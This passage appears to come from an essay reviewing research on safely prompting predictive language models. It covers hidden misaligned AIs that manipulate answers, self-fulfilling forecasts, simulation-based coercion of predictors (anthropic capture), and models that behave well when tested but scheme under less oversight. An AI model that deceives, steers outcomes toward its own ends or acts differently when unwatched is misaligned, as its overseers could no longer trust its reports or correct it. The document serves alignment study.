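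The parallel runs described earlier can also divide up the research. One prompt might describe a year in which many researchers work on reading a model's internal computations, and another might describe a year in which they work on testing. The user then combines the results. This approach fails if each step of the research builds on the one before.

### Asking for no more than people could do

The most modest proposal accepts that no prompt makes it safe to ask for more than humans could produce. Hubinger and colleagues rank requests by the ability they require. The lowest level is a typical person's work, and above it is "max human", the most that a group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in, say, five years. Careful prompts are meant to make requests safe up to that level. Beyond it, the model will almost certainly predict that an AI did the work.

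Even below that level, people should not ask for more ability than the model has. A more impressive condition raises the chance of an AI author, and it doesn't improve the answer once the request exceeds the model's ability. Hubinger and colleagues call the point where the request just matches the model's ability the *capability elicitation frontier*. To find it, they suggest ordering conditions from likely to unlikely, measuring the quality of the answers to each, and stopping when the quality no longer improves.

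Suppose that a hidden misaligned AI has a 1% chance of existing and would match any condition. A user tries three prompts.

| Claimed author of the answer | Chance that people produce such work | Score on test problems | Risk of a manipulated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good student | 50% | 40 | 2% |
| A leading expert | 10% | 55 | 9% |
| The person who solved the whole field | 1% | 55 | 50% |

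The third prompt adds a lot of risk without improving quality, so the user should stop at the second. These figures are invented, and the procedure depends on having problems with answers that people can score, which are scarce in alignment research.

Hubinger and colleagues imagine a modest but useful request, in which a model predicts one particular researcher who has slept well and is in a good mood. People work much better on their best days than on their worst, so a long series of good days would help, and the condition is ordinary.

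They hoped that the first AI systems able to transform the world would have abilities below the "max human" level, so that people could use them to align the next ones. That looks less likely in 2026, at least in mathematics, where AI has solved problems that human experts had long failed to solve. It may still be true of other kinds of work, and AI's abilities relative to humans could differ for each.

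One critic of the approach also argued that a user who limits a model to human-like answers needs a larger model to get the same amount of useful work, and that larger models are more dangerous. The critic suggested it might be safer to train a smaller model to do the work directly and use its full capability. A supporter replied that companies will build the larger models anyway.

### Predictions that bring about what they predict

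Even in a world without misaligned AIs, a prediction can influence what it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model trained on past share prices and news. Its owners ask what a share will cost in a year and trade on the answer. If the model predicts a fall, they sell, and the price falls.

Suppose the share price would end the year at about 100 if nobody saw a forecast. A forecast of 100 would change nothing, a forecast of 60 would start a sell-off that ends at 60, and a forecast of 140 would attract buyers until the price reached 140. All three would come true, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the model should give. Now suppose the price would be within 2 of the forecast after a crash but could be off by 20 in the other two cases. A predictor that accounts for its own influence and minimizes its error would forecast 60.

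The same preference for predictability could be dangerous on a larger scale, because the most predictable worlds aren't good ones. Hubinger and colleagues point out that living people are harder to predict than dead people. Users would presumably refuse to carry out a plan if the model predicted a catastrophe, but they might accept a predictable future that only looks good, because people are poor judges of distant and complicated futures. Some bad forecasts would come true even if everyone disliked them. For example, a shareholder who hears that the share price will fall to 60 is still better off selling.

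It is unclear whether a language model would do any of this. Treutlein notes that a model is trained on text that already exists, so its predictions can't affect their own accuracy, and training never directly rewards it for steering events. Hubinger and colleagues agree, but observe that training doesn't discourage steering either, because the data contains no case in which the model's prediction should have affected events but didn't. The behavior would show up only once people start to act on the model's answers.

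A model can make self-fulfilling predictions without searching for them. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), an AI repeatedly predicted whether people would take one box or two. The AI followed a fixed policy and never updated its predictions, but their accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants changed their behavior. Most of the increase came when the AI always predicted that participants would take both boxes.

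The predicted world will probably also contain people who consult predictors, and these predictors may predict other people who do the same. One predictor in this chain may be predicting a goal-seeking AI, whose text then passes back to the first user. As with the relayed message in the oracle contest, this can bring the risks of a distant future into an answer about the near future.

Treutlein proposed putting models in a strict order. The first would learn only from human text, and each later one only from text by people and earlier models, so that the training data could always be traced back to people. The order doesn't restrict which predictors people use in the future that a model predicts.

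### A world in which nobody reads the answer

The natural remedy is to have the model predict a world in which nobody reads its answer, as a counterfactual oracle does. The prompt might include a log entry in which the forecast stays sealed until the end of the year. Nobody could then react to the forecast, so 100 would be the only one of the three share prices to come true.

If a prompt describes a world where people built a powerful predictor and ignored it, the model may find it more likely that a misaligned AI stopped them from using it, since people rarely ignore such a tool by choice. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that people commit in advance to letting a random number generator decide whether they read each answer. The user then conditions the model on a draw that told them not to read it. Nobody can influence a truly random draw, so conditioning on even a one-in-a-thousand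 result leaves the odds of a hidden AI unchanged.

But the prompt can contain only a report of the draw, and an AI might have tampered with the generator. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a hidden AI exists, and a 10% chance that it rigs the draw if it does. Conditioning on a one-in-a-thousand draw then raises the chance of a hidden AI to about 50%. A one-in-ten draw raises it to only about 2%, but people then have to leave a tenth of their answers unread.

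Other predictors are a more serious problem. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes consider two companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about the same prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own answer but that people will read the other's. In the share example, if the second oracle predicts 60 and people sell, 60 is also the correct answer for the first. Predictions can therefore still be self-fulfilling even though each oracle works as designed.

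As Armstrong and O'Rourke had warned, asking again after an erasure has the same effect within a single company. Predicting a world without the oracle doesn't help either, because people there would want to build one.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the predicted world must contain no powerful AI at all, not just no misaligned AI. They are generally pessimistic about conditioning on an unread answer and slightly more hopeful about this stricter condition. Rubi and Johannes observe that a world without AI may produce good alignment research, but users would learn little from it about how to delay advanced AI. They suggest replacing the oracle in the predicted world with a much simpler one that gives fixed answers. The model would then predict what happens after people read a crude forecast. That prediction has a single answer, and the predicted world is much like ours.

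All these prompts are meant to have the effect of a property that Rubi and Johannes call *consequence-blindness*. A consequence-blind predictor chooses its prediction while ignoring every way the prediction could affect the world. It would treat the share price as fixed, whatever it predicted. Predicting a world without its own influence doesn't quite make a predictor consequence-blind, because it could still choose the prediction for its effects on the real world. Similarly, a person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman can choose the answer that will impress friends, even though the question is purely about fiction. Rubi and Johannes thought that full consequence-blindness was unlikely to arise by itself, and they didn't know how to train for it.

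The Scientist AI design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) used the earlier idea of asking for predictions as if the answer had no influence, for example because somebody deleted it immediately. It added a second copy of the predictor to judge whether showing people the answer would do harm. The paper also noted that if the imagined scenario contradicts the training data, almost any probability could pass as a valid answer.

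Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, let the predictor consider the effects of an answer but keep those effects out of its training. They treat publishing a forecast like any other action whose results the predictor can estimate. It would report, for example, that forecasts of 60, 100 and 140 would each come true if announced. A separate program, which people can inspect, then picks one of the forecasts by written rules.

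This makes the choice visible, which is better than leaving it to whatever the model happened to learn. The choice is still hard, because someone has to write rules that prefer one future to another, and Rubi and Johannes had hoped that a pure predictor would make such judgments unnecessary. Bengio and colleagues also leave open what happens when several such predictors interact, so the case of the two companies remains unsolved.

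### Proofs that a computer can check

All the safeguards so far are meant to control who the predicted author is, but for a formal proof the author may not matter. If a user accepts only proofs that a checking program has verified, a misaligned AI can't get a false theorem accepted unless it finds a flaw in the checker.

Hubinger and colleagues considered formally verifying the model's outputs in 2023 and expected little from it, because nobody knew how to do this for almost any of the outputs people want from a powerful AI. They also thought a checking system would have weaknesses, especially if people read the output, so they went back to assuming that a manipulated answer is always fatal.

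Since then, AI systems have produced valuable verified proofs. In 2026, they solved several long-open mathematical problems with proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. People can accept these results without trusting the AI or reading the proofs line by line.

A predictor could be used in the same way. The user writes the theorem, and the model writes a proof that only the checker reads. Unless the proof attacks the checker, an author who wants to manipulate the user can influence only whether it passes, much like an oracle limited to yes or no. The protection is weaker if the model also writes the theorem, because someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what it appears to mean. The protection disappears if the user reads the model's explanation of why the result is important.

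The 2023 objection still holds for alignment. Most of the advice in an alignment textbook concerns how trained networks will behave, and nobody knows how to write that as a theorem. Claims about strategy and policy are even harder to prove formally. A correct theorem about a simplified model of an AI could still lead people to build something dangerous if they wrongly believed it applied to their system. Verified mathematics could help with parts of the problem, but an AI trying to mislead its readers would do so in the prose around the proofs.

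### Other users

Every prompt in this section protects only the people who use it. Hubinger and colleagues expect other companies to copy a leading company's way of building models, because training a powerful predictor is expensive. They see no similar reason for anyone to copy its caution with prompts, since trying a different prompt costs almost nothing. Even at a careful company, an employee might ask about the distant future without any safeguards, perhaps out of curiosity about their great-grandchildren or to check what their shares will be worth when they retire.

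Suppose a careful team makes 50 requests, each with an independent 0.1% risk of a manipulated answer. The team has about a 5% chance of getting at least one. If other people make 500 requests with an independent 1% risk each, their chance is over 99%, and the careful team's restraint doesn't lower it.

Careful prompts can also help people who want to cause harm. A user who conditions on a war that stopped AI development can ask for that world's weapon designs instead of its alignment research. A terrorist group could use the model to predict a world in which a pandemic prevented advanced AI, and then try to make the virus.

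Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a leading company would have to use its predictor quickly to greatly reduce the danger from AI, while preventing careless use by its own staff. They consider this one of the hardest parts of the approach. Each strange decision that a company makes on a model's advice is also visible to later models. It slightly raises the probability they assign to a hidden AI, so later prompts can include fewer unusual conditions. Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise taking a few reasonable-looking actions with broad effects rather than many odd ones with narrow effects.

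## Predictors that suspect they are being simulated

Even if a prompt describes a world without misaligned AIs, the predictor may doubt that the text comes from the real world. Someone could be running a copy of the predictor on copied or invented data and choosing what the copy sees next. A predictor that takes this possibility seriously has to guess what whoever is running the copy wants in order to predict what comes next.

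The idea began as a way to control a dangerous AI. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses it among methods for limiting what an AI does, alongside cutting the AI off from the outside world and setting hidden traps that shut it down. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation will try to behave in ways the simulators would reward. Bostrom called this *anthropic capture*. ("Anthropic" refers here to reasoning about one's own position as an observer, and has nothing to do with the AI company.)

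Suppose an AI gets 15 units of whatever it wants by seizing power in the real world and 10 by cooperating. If it is in a simulation, the people running the simulation also give it 10 for cooperating, but nothing for seizing power. An AI that puts the chance of a simulation above one third expects to get more by cooperating, even if it is actually in the real world.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) traces the idea to a 2007 message board post by Rolf Nelson. People still disagree about whether it could save anyone. Matolcsi's title is a reply to Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, who had argued that it couldn't.

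A superintelligent AI elsewhere could manipulate an AI that people rely on by running many copies of it, or many AIs that it can't distinguish from itself. The most likely explanation of our AI's data would then be that it is one of the copies, and the superintelligence controls the copies' surroundings. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, credits Christiano with noticing this as a security problem. Yudkowsky was considering an AI whose goals refer to the causes of its data, such as one meant to serve the programmers whose keystrokes it receives. The attacker could make itself the most probable source of those keystrokes.

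A simulator can manipulate a predictor by changing what it expects to observe, even though the predictor has no goals and so can't be bribed or threatened. For example, people might ask a predictor what the news will report after a company releases a new AI. The simulator gives its copies of the predictor all the real data up to the question, then shows them reports that the release went well. If the real predictor assigns a high enough probability to being one of the copies, it will predict those reports too. People then read the prediction and release the AI, without anyone having tampered with the real predictor or its data.

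### Two routes to the suspicion

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways a language model could suspect that it is being simulated. From the start, the model might assign a high probability to being simulated, whatever the user conditions on. This could happen if a future misaligned AI decides to run many simulations of the model to influence it. Alternatively, the model might start with a low probability that rises when the user conditions on something unlikely.

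The first route depends on how the model counts copies of itself. *Probabilities are not the right concept* (Matolcsi, 2026) discusses the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. When she wakes, how likely should she think heads is? Some philosophers say 1/2, because the coin is fair. Others say 1/3, because over many repetitions a third of her wakings follow heads.

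A predictor faces the same question on a much larger scale. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody runs a billion copies of it. If it reasons like the people who answer 1/2, its chance of being a copy is about one in a million, and it can mostly ignore the possibility. If it reasons like the people who answer 1/3, it weights each hypothesis by the number of copies. It then expects a thousand copies for every original, so it puts the chance of being a copy at 99.9%. Ordinary training text would not settle which way a model reasons, because the text is the same in either case.

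The second route is the familiar arithmetic of odds:

odds of a simulation = P(a simulation that would produce the condition) ÷ P(the condition comes about otherwise)

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 10^−6 to a simulation whose operator would produce the condition, and the condition has a probability of 10^−7 without such a simulation. Given the condition, the odds are then 10 to 1 in favor of a simulation, or about 91%. If the condition instead had a probability of one in a thousand without a simulation, the chance of a simulation would be about 0.1%.

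The numerator of this fraction includes only simulations whose operators would bring about this condition. Someone who simulates our century to study history, without intervening, would see the condition as rarely as we would. A model could therefore be fairly sure that it is in that kind of simulation and still give ordinary forecasts, because the text that follows would be the same. The danger comes from operators who arrange the condition and then change what follows it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that, in the extreme case, the model might predict that the operators suddenly alter the world.

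The possibility of simulation also weakens the one condition that a hidden AI could not fake, a truly random draw, because whoever runs a simulation can arrange the result. Hubinger and colleagues give a lucky draw as an example of a condition that would make a model suspicious, since such luck is convenient for someone running a simulation. If the operator would always arrange a result that has a one-in-a-thousand chance in the real world, conditioning on that result multiplies the odds of the simulation, relative to the real world, by a thousand.

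The people in the predicted world may also become suspicious. This is normally harmless, because if some researchers believe they live in a simulation, an accurate prediction will include that belief. But if a user conditions on visible events that are very unlikely in reality and certain in a simulation, the predicted people have strong evidence that they are in one. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this could change their behavior a great deal. For example, researchers who had seen a dozen improbable events help their project might start writing for whoever they thought was reading their work.

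### What the model takes its camera to be

Hubinger and colleagues trace the problem to how the model represents its camera, the process that collected its training text. In one case, the model represents the camera as a specific physical process. It may be unsure about details such as how the text was filtered, but it considers only physical processes that exist in the world today. A feed of identical text inside a simulation would be a different camera, so what that feed shows next is irrelevant to the prediction.

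If a predictive model has to infer the source of its data, any process that could have produced the text so far is a candidate. Solomonoff induction is the purest example because it considers every program that fits the data. A simulation that feeds the model the same text fits perfectly, so it remains a candidate.

A model that predicts what the real camera will record would predict the training text just as well as one that predicts what a simulator will show. Their predictions would differ only when a simulator had a reason to show something different from the real recording, and by then people might already be relying on the model's answers.

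The physical account has to pick out the process directly. If the model instead identifies its camera as "whatever caused the text I am receiving", it has to infer the most likely cause, which Yudkowsky's attacker tries to control. A simulation of the entire planet is a harder case because it would also contain the data centers and the collection software, so even a model with a physical account might have to consider that somebody could alter the planet. But simulating a planet takes far more computation than simulating a stream of text for one model, so fewer attackers could do it.

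### Why no prompt removes the suspicion

A user can state that the text is genuine, add signed statements, or supply the latest measurements from a physics laboratory, but none of these rules out a simulation, because a simulation could include them too. Hubinger and colleagues suggest only that users keep their conditions as likely as possible, which avoids arousing suspicion but gives up much of their ability to steer the prediction.

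The probability that a misaligned AI already exists and the probability that the model assigns to being in a simulation therefore both limit how unlikely a safe condition can be. Asking about the past lowers only the first probability, because a simulation can be set in any year.

Some invented numbers show when the second limit matters. Suppose the model assigns a 1% probability to a hidden misaligned AI existing today and a one-in-a-billion probability to one existing in 1990. For either year, it assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a simulator who would stage whatever the user asks for. For a prompt about today, the simulator is ten thousand times less likely than the hidden AI and makes almost no difference. For a prompt about 1990, it is a thousand times more likely. With these numbers, anthropic capture is mainly a problem for people who have already got around the first limit.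 However, if the model weights hypotheses by how many copies of itself they contain, the simulator could matter most for every prompt.

### An honest oracle and an alien war

Christiano's original argument used the universal prior. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi does without it and uses a hypothetical in which people have built a superintelligent oracle that always honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. When a neighboring alien civilization demands territory, people ask the oracle how likely their president is to approve, ten years from now, of how they handled the crisis, first if they go to war and then if they give in.

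Ordinarily, war would be the better choice, since the humans would probably win and the aliens' demands are harsh and unjust. But the oracle also considers that it may be in a simulation. Simulating only an oracle and its observations at an important moment takes little compute, so there could be millions of such simulations for every real case. A likely reason to run them is to influence real oracles that reason this way. The oracle then estimates which values the simulators probably have, and concludes that the aliens' values are more common across the universe than human ones. It expects most simulators to show it a disapproving president after a war and an approving one after a surrender, so it tells the humans that surrender is more likely to win the president's approval.

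The story gives no figures, but some invented ones show how much it needs. In the real world, say, the president would approve 90% of the time after a war and 30% after a surrender. In simulations, 60% of operators reward surrender and 40% reward war. If the oracle is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, its forecasts are:

approval after war = 0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 40% ≈ 41%

approval after surrender = 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 60% ≈ 60%

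With these figures, surrender has the better forecast whenever the oracle puts the chance of a simulation above 75%. If the operators split 51 to 49, the threshold rises to about 97%. If they split evenly, war always has the better forecast, though by a small margin. So the simulators need a majority, but a very small one is enough if the oracle is nearly certain that it is in a simulation.

Matolcsi thinks the universal-prior version has the same structure. In that version, the simulators may run only one simulation, but it gets a large weight because they put it somewhere that takes few bits to describe. Here, the weight comes from the number of simulations. Matolcsi argues in the 2026 post that this number could be enormous, because a civilization spread across a galaxy would have vastly more energy than the minds that lived through its early, decisive centuries. On this view, even a one-in-a-billion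 chance that such a civilization spends a billionth of its resources on simulating minds in that period would make simulated minds far outnumber real ones.

### Probabilities and stakes

According to Matolcsi, an honest oracle gives such bad advice partly because its probabilities differ from those of the people who consult it. In the story, a farmer whose planet goes to the aliens protests that nobody would simulate a poor farmer's life in such detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed, but from its own point of view, the farmer is one sentence in its data.

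Matolcsi attributes the problem more to the question the oracle is asked. Even if the oracle and the people using it agreed about everything, including the chance that they were all in a simulation, they would still be easy to exploit, because simulating one planet takes few resources compared with what its decisions could affect. A bad treaty loses people large parts of the universe if they are in the real world, but almost nothing if they are in a simulation, which ends soon or covers very little. People who care about consequences should therefore weight each possibility by how much their decision would affect if it were true, and an oracle that reports plain probabilities doesn't do that.

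Suppose the oracle is again 99% sure that it is in a simulation, but the decision matters a million times as much in the real world as in a simulation. The real world gets a weight of 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000, and the simulations together get 0.99. The weighted forecast is almost exactly the ordinary one, at 90% for war and 30% for surrender.

Matolcsi applies this to everyday choices too. While writing the 2024 post alone at a desk, Matolcsi thought it quite possible that the scene was a short simulation, which its operators might end by writing a thank-you message in the sky. Matolcsi would still have refused a $100 bet on seeing the message, because the winnings would be worthless in a world about to end. By 2026, Matolcsi had stopped giving probabilities for such questions and instead asked what exact bet or decision was at issue.

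A commenter on the 2024 post objected that this only moves the difficulty, because working out how much a decision matters in each possible world still requires a probability for each world, and choosing those probabilities was the original problem. Matolcsi replied that weighted decisions are still harder to exploit, since a simulator gains nothing by running millions of tiny worlds if the person being simulated doesn't care much about tiny worlds. The simulator could instead offer something of real value in the outer universe, but that would be a trade, which people might reasonably accept.

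The reply works for a person making a decision but helps much less with a predictor. Weighting by stakes requires a view about what matters, which a system with no aim beyond prediction lacks. People could do the weighting themselves if the predictor gave them separate forecasts for the real world and for simulations. But they can condition only on observations, and "this is the real world" is a fact they can't observe. An oracle that understood the request could provide both forecasts, but a language model that only continues text would treat the request as more text to continue.

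### Objections to the story

Several commenters doubted that the oracle could work out what the simulators want. If an unknown civilization is as likely to want one thing as its opposite, its influence cancels out. Matolcsi answered that all possible simulators would gain if people handed power to an AI whose job is to estimate the values of possible simulators and then serve them. Matolcsi also expected a superintelligent AI with a lot of computing power to learn at least something about the distribution of those values, and thought this would be enough.

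One commenter compared the oracle to someone who hands over $5 because a stranger threatens to simulate everyone on Earth in torment. Anyone could exploit a mind that gave in to such threats, and people don't hand over the money. The commenter thought companies would train this weakness out of their chatbots long before they built anything superhuman, since otherwise users could extort offensive remarks from them with the same kind of threat. Matolcsi agreed that training won't produce such an oracle and expected that none of this would matter in practice for some time.

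Training a chatbot to refuse threats may not prevent this error. That training shapes how it answers people who make threats, but in Matolcsi's story, nobody makes a threat in the oracle's data. The simulators affect the oracle's answer through the probability it assigns to being in their simulation. A forecast that is wrong for this reason would look like any other forecast, so companies may not notice the mistake, and they can't train against it unless they do.

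Another complaint was that the oracle is bad at its job, because its makers wanted to know what would happen in the real world and it predicted what it would see in a simulation. One commenter proposed building an oracle whose goal is to answer accurately for its makers in the real world, so that its performance in simulations is irrelevant to that goal. This amounts to giving the oracle the physical account of its camera. That is probably the right goal, but the proposal doesn't show that training would produce an oracle that has it.

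Another doubt concerned the resources needed, since a simulation has to be detailed and consistent enough to convince a superintelligence. This doubt is weaker for a language model, which sees the world only through text. A future AI on Earth could start from archives of the same text that the model learned from. But it would still have to know which questions people had asked, and it would need a reason to use resources to influence a prediction that people had already read. That reason would have to resemble the reason for writing a message to people in a world where an erasure never happened.

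Before the change of mind described earlier, Wyeth rejected the argument in these comments as too informal, because intuitions about the bit counts involved are unreliable.

### Whether a trained predictor would care

One hope is that a language model will not represent the possibility that it is being simulated. Representing it doesn't improve predictions of the training text, so training doesn't favor using capacity on it. Hubinger and colleagues think the model might represent it anyway if it learns a very general method of searching for explanations of its data, because that search would turn up the simulation hypothesis.

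Training would do little to discourage the hypothesis either. If a model assigned a one-in-a-million chance, at every token, to an interruption by simulators that never came, its loss would rise by a negligible 1.4 millionths of a bit per token. A hypothesis in which the simulators wait for one decisive question would not raise the loss at all, since it makes the same predictions as the ordinary explanation of the data throughout training. Avoiding the problem therefore depends on the model never forming the hypothesis. That seems plausible for the language models of 2023 but harder to rely on as models get better at reasoning about where their data comes from. The 2023 models were trained on plenty of philosophy and fiction about the simulation hypothesis, but that is different from using it to explain their own input.

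Perhaps a model could consider the hypothesis that it is being simulated and dismiss it on principle, as a person might refuse to pay any blackmailer. Nobody gains by blackmailing someone who is known never to pay, and a simulator gains nothing by running copies of a predictor that ignores the possibility of being simulated. But such a refusal is a policy adopted for its results, and Hubinger and colleagues doubt that an otherwise pure predictor would have one. They think that getting it would probably mean training something closer to an agent, which people use predictors to avoid.

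*Conditioning Predictive Models* concludes that neither prompts nor the basic training techniques it considers are likely to solve the problem. Being confident in a solution would probably require interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. Researchers would have to find the part of the model that represents the source of its data and check that it represents the physical process rather than a simulation. Nobody could do this in 2023. The check would also have to cover unusual prompts, because a model might suspect a simulation only when a prompt is strange enough to suggest one. For example, a model that looks safe when predicting ordinary web pages could still change its answer when asked to predict a textbook from 2050.

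### Suspecting a test

A predictor's suspicion that it is being simulated is easy to confuse with the more familiar suspicion that a model may have of being tested. Companies test their models in invented situations, with made-up emails and fake files. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) starts from research in which models behaved well under evaluation and schemed when they expected less oversight. A model that does this must have some way of judging which case it is in.

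A model that suspects a test is making an ordinary and often correct inference about who wrote the prompt. This inference fits a physical account of the camera, because testers are people at a company who type text into a computer. Even a model that is certain it is being tested can have an accurate picture of the outside world, so if the testers ask it to forecast next year's Alignment Forum, the test doesn't change its forecast. A model that believes in a simulator with aims has a different view of its entire history, including its training data. It expects the simulator to decide what it will observe next, so its forecast depends on what the simulator wants.

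The line is less clear for an agent in an elaborate test, because the testers control everything it sees to find out whether it misbehaves, which in effect makes them small-scale simulators. A model that readily detects such tests has some of the ability that anthropic capture requires, because it infers what process produced its input. But a model's frequent remarks about tests are not evidence that it gives any weight to simulators outside our world.

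Habdank proposes deliberately teaching an AI that our universe is a simulation whose purpose is to train humanity for tasks in the reality outside. *Simulation Theology* compares deceptive AIs to people with psychopathic traits, and cites research suggesting that such people behave better if they believe in an all-seeing judge. The simulation belief is meant to have the same effect on an AI. Under this belief, an AI that harms or subdues people makes the simulation useless, so the simulation's operator is likely to step in or shut it down, which would end the AI too. The AI can't know exactly what the operator wants, which is supposed to discourage clever schemes.

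Habdank presents this as a hypothesis to test, whether or not the belief is true. The plan is to first train existing models on scenarios that use the belief and measure their honesty, and finally to build the belief into a model's first stage of training. Habdank reports no results and concedes that an AI might only pretend to believe the story, or might reject it in favor of a simpler one.

The proposal is close to Bostrom's method and is meant for AIs that act. Training a predictor this way would be a mistake. Suppose an unsafe AI would cause a disaster 20% of the time, and people ask the trained model whether to release it. If the model believes that the operator would prevent half of these disasters, it forecasts 10% instead of 20%. The belief would also make it more dangerous to condition on unlikely events, because Habdank wants the AI to treat humanity's lucky escapes as signs that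 the operator is helping. Careful users would put such events in a prompt, for example by describing a world in which a string of fortunate events gives alignment researchers thirty more years.

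## Changes to training proposed as safeguards

Habdank's plan would end by building a belief into a model's training data. Hubinger and colleagues considered more ordinary changes to the training data, meant to influence which authors the model predicts. These changes affect what the model learns, while a prompt can only draw on what it has already learned.

When a user asks for excellent work, the chance of getting a misaligned AI's answer is the product of two probabilities, both estimated after the condition:

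P(misaligned AI author) = P(AI author) × P(misaligned, given an AI author)

Suppose a request for brilliant research makes it 90% likely that the model predicts text written by an AI, and one such AI in ten is misaligned. The risk of predicting a misaligned AI's text is then 9%. A developer could halve this risk by making AI authors half as likely, or by halving the share of them that are misaligned. The proposals of 2023 mostly aim to make AI authors less likely. Most experiments since then have changed how the model predicts an AI will behave.

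### Tags and time order

The easiest change is to add the date and web address tags described earlier. Hubinger and colleagues credit Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds with a good way to do this, which is to insert the tags at random points in the text, with the date and address in random order. The model then learns to fill in a tag anywhere. A user whose prompt is the start of a research paper from 2040 could open a tag partway through and see how the model fills it in. If the model gives the address of a fan-fiction site, the prompt has failed and the user can change it.

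A tag doesn't reveal the real author, though. A hidden AI that publishes under a researcher's name gets the same date and address as the researcher would. Tags can even raise the risk, because they rule out harmless explanations. In the earlier example of 99 real textbooks, 100 manipulated ones and 1,000 novels and hoaxes, a tag that excluded every novel and hoax would raise the chance of a manipulated textbook from 8% to 50%. It would raise the chance of a real one by nearly as much, so the model would become both more useful and more dangerous.

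Hubinger and colleagues also hope that tags will make a model less likely to treat a strange condition as something a user typed. They concede that a capable model may not be fooled, because some things are easier to check than to produce. It is easy to check that two large primes multiply to a particular number, for example, but the person writing the prompt may have no way to find those primes. If a genuine page would contain them and the prompt leaves them out, the omission is evidence that a user wrote the prompt.

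Training in time order gives a model practice at forecasting, but mostly over short steps. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model that reliably predicts a short step could repeat it many times to forecast further ahead. Errors would build up, however. If each monthly step has a 99% chance of staying on a plausible course of history, a forecast from the end of 2026 to the end of 2050 would take 288 steps and stay on such a course about 6% of the time.

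The web of the 2020s contains more AI writing each year, so a model trained on data in chronological order should extend that trend and predict a future with many AI authors. Chronological training may give users better access to predictions of the real future, but it does not make those predictions safer to read.

Some existing models come close to this design. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper about models of historical Polish, describes ChronoGPT, a series of yearly versions from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by its date. TiMaGPT is a set of twelve small models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022. The developers of both wanted fair tests of forecasting, since a model whose training text covers the share prices of 2015 can't really forecast them. Success in those tests would be little evidence that a model could predict a textbook written decades after its cutoff.

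### Training only on older text

Training only on text from before advanced AI lowers the probability a model assigns to a misaligned AI already existing in secret. Suppose this probability is one in 100,000 for a model whose text ends in 2015 and 1% for a model whose text ends in 2026. If the user supplies a condition that comes true naturally one time in a thousand, but that such an AI would always make true, the chance of a manipulated answer is about 1% with the 2015 model and 91% with the 2026 model.

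This advantage shrinks as the predicted date moves forward, because the older model may predict that people will build such an AI. Hubinger and colleagues would therefore use it only for predictions up to the present. But without an unusual condition, such as a huge alignment programme that began in 2016, a forecast of 2015 to 2026 would mostly resemble research that people have already done. The older model has no later data that contradicts such a condition, whereas a prompt about a different past conflicts with what a newer model has seen in training.

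The main drawback is the loss of data, which Hubinger and colleagues expected to make such models much less capable. They suggested building a dataset from the text available now that would be large and rich enough to train good models far into the future.

Researchers have since trained several models on text from before a fixed year, though for history and forecasting rather than safety. The largest in early 2026 was talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026). *Introducing talkie* compares it with a model of the same design trained on the modern web with the same amount of computation. The two were similar in basic language and numeracy, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap.

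Levine and colleagues also tested whether talkie, a model trained on text from before digital computers, could learn to program from a few examples in its prompt. It solved only problems that needed one-line answers or small changes to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that shifts every letter forward by five places, and talkie changed a plus sign to a minus to write the function that reverses the shift.

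In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model called TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913. They compared it with other models on easy multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. They also tested how many events from before its cutoff each historical model could date and describe correctly.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Science questions answered correctly | Earlier events recalled |
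|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | up to 1900 | 37% | 6% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1700 to 1913 | 43% | 6% |
| talkie | 13 billion | before 1931 | 56% | 35% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | web, up to 2019 | 51% | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | web, up to 2025 | 77% | not tested |

The science scores are for base models and the recall scores for post-trained versions. The best historical model did much worse on the science questions than a modern model less than a third of its size. A 2015 cutoff would reduce capability far less than a 1930 cutoff because it would keep two decades of the web, and it would also avoid most of the errors from scanning old pages. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on raw machine-read pages reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple clean-up raised this to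 about 70%.

Some text from after the cutoffs leaked into the historical models' training data. For example, talkie could describe laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president, and gave some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to series of volumes that the library had dated by the year the series began. No historical model could date and describe more than 0.1% of the events after its cutoff, but this is partly because the models recalled little even about events before their cutoffs.

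A few misdated pages could seriously weaken an early training-data cutoff as a safeguard, because one reliable page from 2026 is enough to establish that capable AIs will exist. An early cutoff also doesn't remove the idea of hostile machines, since the word "robot" itself comes from a 1920 Czech play in which artificial workers wipe out humanity.

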